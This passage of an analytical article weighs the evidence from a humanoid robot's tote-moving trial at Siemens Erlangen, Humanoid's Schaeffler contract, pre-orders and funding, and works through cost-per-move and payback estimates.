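| Complex capabilities | Stairs, obstacles, precision, reaction speed | – |
| Cleanroom suitability | Particles, outgassing, ease of cleaning | Potentially suitable for ISO Class 5 |
| Functional safety | Stability, collision force, response to failures | Good self-stabilisation, but collision forces above 500 newtons |
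| Cybersecurity | Handling of vulnerabilities, resistance to attacks | A Bluetooth flaw let attackers take full control; since fixed |
| Energy efficiency | Battery life, power consumption | 2 h 49 min standing, 1 h 49 min in mixed use |

A force of 500 newtons is about the weight of a 51 kg person. The G1 is a small robot, so the result is a reason not to judge a robot's danger by its size. Manufacturers also rarely publicize flaws that let a stranger take over their robots by Bluetooth, which is a good reason for outside testing.

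Fraunhofer's battery results for the G1 specify what the robot was doing. While standing still, it used about 64% as much power as in the mixed scenario, so a robot of this type would drain much of its battery just waiting for totes. Humanoid gives the HMND 01 a battery life of four hours but doesn't describe the work, so the two robots' figures can't be compared directly. Testing the HMND 01 with Fraunhofer's method could produce a comparable figure.

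The benchmark would still not show how good the Erlangen result was. Its six areas cover a robot's properties and general abilities, but not throughput or the success rate on a complete factory job. A common destacking test would have to specify the totes, their weight, the stack height, the distance to the conveyor, a minimum number of attempts and a rule for counting human help. One simple measure would be the number of totes delivered per hour of human work. A person with a conveyor five metres away would score 240, as would a robot that delivered 480 totes in a shift and needed two hours of help.

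Fraunhofer plans to test more robots and build a database of results. Because companies commission the tests, the early results may come mainly from robots whose makers expect them to do well.

### Does the job need a humanoid?

The usual argument for giving robots a human shape is that they can fit into existing workplaces and use tools and machines made for people. Fraunhofer IPA's *Leitfaden Wirtschaftlichkeit Humanoider Roboter* (2026), a guide to the economics of humanoid robots, explains this. The shape also makes it easy to return to manual work, which Metzner values.

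Agility adds that robot arms and driverless vehicles do one specialised task well, while a humanoid can perform "a wide variety of unrelated tasks". Its examples from GXO are weaker than this claim, because Digit's two jobs there, moving totes from mobile robots to a conveyor and stacking totes on the floor, were closely related. Humanoid and Schaeffler argue more specifically that fixed arms would stand idle too often in ring picking, whereas a mobile robot could serve several machines. This is the strongest argument for such a robot, and it is easy to test by counting how many hours a day the fixed arms and the mobile robot would each work. The two companies said they had done such an analysis but did not publish the numbers.

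None of this requires a complete human body. Fraunhofer IPA (2025) reported the view that a wheeled platform, or even a stationary robot with two arms, would be more practical. Schaeffler's representative at CES said the company did not need legs on its even floors. The HMND 01 is already a compromise of this kind. A critic could also question whether it needs the torso and head, since a vehicle with one ordinary robot arm might have moved the totes at Erlangen if they were light and narrow enough to hold from one side.

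The software limits the advantage of versatile hardware. Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026), in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, distinguish models that engineers can adapt to a new task with little effort from true generalists, which would need only an instruction or a demonstration on the spot. Humanoid says its models still need training for new skills, so they belong in the first group. Even if the robot is physically capable of many jobs, a factory can use it only for those it has been trained to do and that someone has checked for safety.

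Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen assessed 324 robot models against 149 criteria for industrial use and called the models' maturity "limited and uneven". Even the best met only a fraction of the criteria. Kube and Hadwiger work in Siemens' factory automation business, so the findings are hard to dismiss as an outsider's scepticism. A language model did much of the scoring, which the researchers checked against experts' judgements. They deliberately made the scoring conservative, so the exact scores may be too low. The general result is still a useful check on Sokolov's claim, a month later, that humanoid robots were ready for industry.

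Companies are combining humanoids with conventional machines. At BMW, the humanoid placed the parts and conventional robots welded them. In BMW's new sorting job, Figure 03 will fill a trolley, and an automated tugger train or transport robot will take it to the line. At GXO, mobile robots bring the totes and Digit lifts them. BMW calls humanoids a "complement to existing automation", which seems a more realistic role than replacing machines that already work well.

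Destacking is an awkward fit for that role because it is orderly enough for a conventional machine to do. Fraunhofer's *Humanoid Capabilities Navigator*, a scale for matching robots to jobs, rates operating a machine as less demanding than loading a truck because the process is more structured. But structure also makes a job easier for conventional machines, which are cheaper and faster than humanoids. Humanoids can therefore do structured jobs first, even though the case for buying them is strongest in less structured ones.

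Sorting mixed car parts is closer to the work where a humanoid might have an advantage, because the parts vary and their order changes with every car. Siemens would learn less from a faster run with the same totes than from a trial in which the robot emptied stacks in the morning, picked parts from shelves in the afternoon, and needed less human time for both jobs than doing them by hand.

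## Has the trial led to regular use, and could it pay?

Siemens has not announced a trial of that kind, or any other follow-up with the robot at Erlangen. By early December 2026, nearly 11 months after Humanoid reported the proof of concept complete, there was no public sign of an order, a second trial or a robot working in another Siemens plant.

In January, the partners called the trial a first step towards a long-term collaboration and said they were open to more use cases. The Robot Report wrote that they "may progress toward a broader rollout", but in April The Next Web (2026) noted that they had given no roadmap for one.

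On 20 October Siemens presented its new AI applications at Erlangen and wrote that it was investing €500 million in the site, which it plans to expand through 2030. Siemens did not mention humanoid robots, but more applications are due in the coming months, so the robot could still return.

Stronger evidence comes from July, when Humanoid (2026) announced that it had raised a large investment. The company listed Siemens among its partners, but the only deployment agreement it named was with Schaeffler. A company raising money has good reason to mention an order from Siemens if it has one. Schaeffler and Bosch also invested in that round, but Siemens was not among the named investors.

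In September, however, *34,000 Pre-Orders, $2.4 Billion Pipeline* (Koetsier, 2026) referred to "major pilots underway with Siemens, SAP, and Ford". This most likely refers to Humanoid's known trials with the three companies, all finished by the spring, although taken literally it would mean a new Siemens trial.

Siemens may be waiting for Humanoid's next model or a certified one, or it may be testing robots without publicity. It may have decided the job didn't justify using a robot. Nothing published so far favours one explanation over the others.

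### Schaeffler, from hundreds to "thousands"

Schaeffler moved faster. In October 2025, Humanoid announced the results of the two companies' first trial, and less than seven months later they had a binding contract.

The first version of the agreement with Schaeffler, in January 2026, was a partnership to put hundreds of robots in its factories over five years. It was to begin in 2026–2027 with "beta-stage" robots, according to Drives & Controls' *UK humanoid developer will supply 100s of robots to Schaeffler* (2026).

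On 13 May, Humanoid (2026) announced the binding agreement, which "targets" a four-digit number of wheeled robots by 2032. SiliconANGLE's *Humanoid raises $152M at $1.35B valuation to bring human-like robots into factories* (2026) puts the number between 1,000 and 2,000. Humanoid promises "thousands" in its headline, which fits only the very top of that range.

The first phase is much smaller in scope. It runs from December 2026 to June 2027 at two German sites:

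- In Herzogenaurach, robots will handle boxes in live production. This is the closest planned use to the Erlangen job.
- In Schweinfurt, Humanoid has three months to demonstrate what the robots can do and test their integration. Three months on site follow, to check whether they can run stably and continuously at close to full production scale.

Humanoid did not say how many robots the first phase involves or what Schaeffler will pay. It is also unclear how many robots Schaeffler must take if the first phase goes badly. The contract is binding, but "targets" is a weak word for an obligation, and the companies plan to keep assessing performance after the initial stages. The firm commitment may therefore cover little more than the first phase. As of early December, there was no public report that the first phase had begun.

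Humanoid will also buy more than half of the joint actuators for its wheeled robots from Schaeffler through 2031, and it expects to buy at least a million. The current robot has 29 joints, so even if Schaeffler supplied every actuator, a million would be enough for about 34,500 robots. Supplying 2,000 robots for Schaeffler's own factories would take only 58,000 actuators. The forecast therefore assumes that Humanoid will sell tens of thousands of robots to other customers.

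Schaeffler is now Humanoid's customer, supplier and shareholder. It gains from the robots' success even if they save little in its own factories, so its order is weaker evidence of their value than an order from a company with nothing to sell to Humanoid. The order is still much better evidence than a trial, because Schaeffler's production managers will have to work with the machines.

Schaeffler is working with more than one robot maker. In October, Koetsier (2026) reported in *Hexagon Is Putting 1,000 Humanoid Robots In Schaeffler Factories* that Schaeffler had committed to robots from Hexagon, a Swedish measurement technology group. The same month, Schaeffler opened a factory in Taicang, China, where six humanoid robots sort, assemble by pressing, inspect and pack parts (Monika, 2026, *Schaeffler opens Taicang factory integrating humanoid robot production and training*). These six are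 probably another company's, because Humanoid's rollout starts in Germany.

The robots will arrive at a difficult time for Schaeffler's workforce. In early November the company announced that it would cut 3,460 jobs in Europe, about 2,660 of them in Germany and most of them in 2027 and 2028. The cuts affect Herzogenaurach and Schweinfurt. According to *3460 Stellen weg* (Ciupek, 2026), Schaeffler blamed the crisis in the European car industry and high staff costs in Germany, among other things. It did not blame robots, though high staff costs would also make a robot worth buying.

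### A funding round, a late Beta and a factory in Bühl

Humanoid raised $152 million on 21 July 2026, at a valuation of $1.35 billion including that money, as Reuters' *Robotics startup Humanoid raises $152 million Series A round* reported the same day. If all the new money bought new shares, investors received about 11% of the company. Prime Movers Lab, an American venture capital firm, led the round, which brought Humanoid's total funding to $270 million.

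The valuation reflects what investors expect from the company and is weak evidence of how well the robot performed at Erlangen. But the money makes Humanoid more likely to survive long enough to support a robot for several years, which matters to any factory thinking of buying one.

Part of the money is for the Beta. In September 2025 Humanoid planned to launch it in the third quarter of 2026, Wessling reported. By July 2026 the company planned to start the roll-out in the fourth quarter. These may be different steps, since a launch can come before the first deliveries, but no launch had been announced by early December. Humanoid still presents the Alpha as its core product on its home page. If the Beta is late, Schaeffler's first phase will have to start late or start with the Alpha.

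Bosch plans to begin series production of the robots in Bühl, Germany, in August 2027, starting with several hundred, according to Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Ab August 2027* (2026). Humanoid will continue to develop them in London. Bosch is also considering whether to supply its own drives, motors and sensors, which could mean competing with Schaeffler for some of the parts.

Given the date, the Bühl factory will probably build the Gamma, the generation after the Beta. Buyers of the first mass-produced robots would then get a machine two generations newer than the one at Erlangen. It should be better, but the Erlangen figures can't show how much better, or whether its new parts will introduce faults.

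Koetsier reports that Humanoid wants to scale production to 150,000 robots by 2030. If Bosch built 500 in the first year, output would have to grow almost sevenfold every year for three years to reach that annual rate. Car factories work at such volumes, but Humanoid would first need customers for that many robots.

### What does a pre-order commit a buyer to?

Humanoid's evidence for those customers is its pre-orders. In December 2025, Sokolov said the company had 19,500, along with four completed trials and three under way (Hernández Dalas, 2025, *Humanoid says its first bipedal robot can start walking*). By July 2026, the claimed number of pre-orders was 34,000 (Stanciuc, 2026, *London robotics startup Humanoid raises $152M Series A*).

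Humanoid has not published the terms of its 34,000 pre-orders. A pre-order could involve a deposit and a fixed price, or it could be a letter from a company saying it might want 500 robots if they work. Without the terms, we can't count any of the pre-orders as sales.

The pre-orders are most likely expressions of interest. When Humanoid had 19,500 of them, it had completed or started only seven trials. Unless the trial customers wanted almost 2,800 robots each on average, many companies had pre-ordered a robot they had never tried. Few companies would sign a firm contract on that basis. Humanoid also left the number out of its July funding announcement, which mentioned only "one of the strongest pipelines in the industry".

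The figures are easier to compare when sorted by how much each one commits the customer to.

| Stage | What the customer has agreed to | Public figure |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-order | Unknown, probably nothing binding | 34,000 robots |
| Trial | A short test of one or a few tasks | Four completed and three under way in December 2025; more since |
| Signed deployment | A contract with phases | One customer, Schaeffler, with a target of 1,000–2,000 robots by 2032 |
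| Regular use | Routine work with no planned end | No robots confirmed by early December 2026 |

The Erlangen trial belongs in the second row. The upper figure for Schaeffler equals only 6% of the pre-orders, and it is unclear whether Humanoid includes Schaeffler's robots in the pre-order total.

Humanoid is not unusually far behind. *Humanoid robots* (2026), by the consulting firm Roland Berger, describes the whole market as still in its prototyping phase, with deployments "measured in dozens rather than thousands". It puts worldwide venture capital and strategic investment in humanoid robots at about $10 billion.

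### What does it cost to move one tote?

Whether regular use makes sense depends on the cost of each successful move:

cost per move = (robot's cost per hour + cost of human help per hour) ÷ successful moves per hour

Humanoid has published neither a purchase price nor a rental rate. The best clue is Koetsier's figure of $2.4 billion for the 34,000 pre-orders, which works out at about $71,000 per robot. This may include services or assume lower prices in future, so it is only a rough guide. Siemens has not published what an hour of logistics work costs at Erlangen. The example therefore rests on these assumptions:

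- The robot costs €70,000 and lasts five years, which makes €14,000 a year.
- Training it for the task, assessing the risks and connecting it to the conveyor cost €30,000 once, or €6,000 a year over the same period.
- Maintenance, software and support cost €10,000 a year.
- An hour of a worker's time costs €30, including the employer's social security contributions, holidays and sick leave. A large plant with union wages may well pay more.
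- The factory works 250 days a year. Electricity, interest and floor space are left out.

The robot then costs €30,000 a year, or €15 an hour if it works eight hours a day and €7.50 an hour if it works 16.

The example also counts all 60 moves an hour as successful, which is the reading most favourable to Humanoid. It starts with six minutes of human help an hour, enough for one minute on each failure at a success rate of about 90%.

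| Moves per hour | Hours per day | Human help per hour | Cost per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8 | 60 minutes | 75 cents |
| 60 | 8 | 6 minutes | 30 cents |
| 60 | 8 | 1 minute | 26 cents |
| 60 | 16 | 6 minutes | 18 cents |
| 120 | 8 | 6 minutes | 15 cents |
| 120 | 16 | 6 minutes | 9 cents |
| 120 | 16 | 1 minute | 7 cents |

A person who moves 240 totes an hour to a conveyor five metres away costs 12.5 cents per tote. At the Erlangen pace of 60 totes an hour, the robot costs more than twice as much per tote if it works one shift a day and needs six minutes of help an hour. To match the person's cost at that pace, it would have to work 16 hours a day without help.

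The robot compares better with a person when the totes have to travel further. With the conveyor 15 metres away, a person moves about 109 totes an hour, at a cost of 28 cents each, and the robot is nearly competitive. But the robot would also have to drive further, so it could keep up 60 moves an hour only if the Erlangen figure already included a drive of that length.

Letting the person who stays beside the robot do other work cuts the cost from 75 cents to 30. Reducing the remaining help from six minutes an hour to one saves only another four cents, far less than doubling the robot's pace would. The higher success rates that Humanoid has since reported in its own tests are therefore most valuable if they let people leave the robot alone.

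Long working days are harder to achieve than the table suggests. At four hours per charge, the robot needs four full charges to work 16 hours. If the factory runs around the clock, the robot can charge for up to two hours after each run and still work 16 hours a day. In a factory with two eight-hour shifts, work would stop while the robot charges, unless staff can swap the battery quickly or a second robot takes over.

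### Could it pay for itself in a year?

Koetsier writes that Humanoid is "aiming for" payback within a year, which is a goal, not a customer's result. He also cites tasks at 1.5 times human speed with 99% success, but these figures support the goal less than they seem to because they come from different tests. The speed was measured against remote-controlled demonstrations in the ring-feeding test, and the success rate comes from the tote-lifting test.

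In the example, the factory spends €100,000 before the robot starts work and €10,000 on upkeep in the first year. To recover all of it in that year, the factory needs the robot to save €110,000 of labour after subtracting the time people spend helping it. At €30 an hour, that is about 3,670 hours, or 14 hours and 40 minutes every working day.

At Erlangen the robot would have saved far less. By the earlier estimate, it would save two hours of carrying a day but need 48 minutes of help. The net gain of 1 hour and 12 minutes is worth €36 a day, or €9,000 a year. That is less than the upkeep, so the robot would never pay for itself.

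Even a much better robot would take twice as long to pay for itself as Humanoid is aiming for. If it made 120 moves an hour for 16 hours a day and needed one minute of help an hour, it would save 7 hours and 44 minutes of work a day. After upkeep, the factory would gain €48,000 a year and recover its money in just over two years, which might still satisfy many buyers.

The next table shows how many hours of paid work the robot must save each working day to pay for itself in a year, again assuming €10,000 of upkeep. The number of hours depends heavily on prices and wages.

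| Robot and set-up together | Labour at €20 an hour | Labour at €30 an hour | Labour at €40 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50,000 | 12 h | 8 h | 6 h |
| €100,000 | 22 h | 14 h 40 min | 11 h |
| €150,000 | Impossible (32 h) | 21 h 20 min | 16 h |

With cheap robots and expensive labour, payback in a year is realistic if the robot can replace most of one person's shift. With the figures in the middle of the table, it has to replace almost two full shifts. A factory that buys several robots for the same job can also spread some of the set-up cost across them, so each robot has to replace less labour to pay for itself in a year.

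Even the Erlangen pace could be enough in one situation. Suppose a machine delivers one tote a minute and a worker has to stay there all day to take the totes away, with no time for other tasks in between. A robot making 60 moves an hour then saves the whole shift, although a person could work four times as fast. Over two shifts, with six minutes of help an hour, it saves 14 hours and 24 minutes of work a day and pays for itself in just over a year.

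Humanoid's goal is plausible for some workstations and out of reach for others, depending on how many hours of paid work the robot replaces each day. The robot's speed alone doesn't determine this. Slow-moving jobs that still occupy a worker full-time may be less common than they look, because factories usually try to give waiting workers something else to do. The work at the Erlangen stack was probably not such a job, because stacked totes can wait until someone has 15 minutes free.

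Renting shifts risk from the customer to the supplier. Under the Schaeffler agreement, Humanoid provides the robots as a service that includes maintenance, updates and round-the-clock technical support, so Schaeffler does not have to buy machines that might be obsolete in two years. If Humanoid's staff also help the robots remotely, Schaeffler avoids that labour cost, but Humanoid has to pay it and recover it through the rent.

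In the same example, the highest rent a factory could afford, before any set-up costs, is €750 a month for the savings at Erlangen and €9,000 a month for a robot that takes over two full shifts with six minutes of help an hour.
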